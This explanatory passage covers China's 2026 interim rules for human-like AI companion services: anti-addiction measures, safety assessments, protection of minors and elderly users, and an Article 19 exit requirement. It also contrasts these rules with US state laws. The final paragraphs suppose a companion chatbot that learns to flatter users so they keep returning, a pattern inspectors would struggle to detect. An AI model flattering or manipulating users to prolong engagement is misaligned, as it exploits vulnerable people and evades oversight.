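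China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. This would include a companion app, but probably not a chatbot that only calculates paint quantities. The rules are based partly on China's laws on data security and personal information, so a developer that trains on companion chats has to consider those laws too.

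User dependence was one reason for China's rules on AI companion services. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists it among the risks that became more prominent as these services grew. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must take measures against addiction, carry out safety assessments and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. Under Article 19, they must also give users a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

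An exit requirement addresses one way a chatbot can lengthen conversations. An inspector can test it without access to the training data by saying goodbye and recording what happens. But a chatbot that lets people leave easily could still have learned from their return visits to flatter them, which an inspector would find much harder to detect.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛 [Xin], 2026) compares legislation in California and New York with the draft of China's rules and describes the American approach as narrower. In Xin's account, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how close a relationship with a chatbot should become, and intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable in such relationships and regulates how companies design the service. If Xin is right about the American laws, a company whose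 companion app handled suicidal messages properly could still reward the model during training for keeping other users talking.
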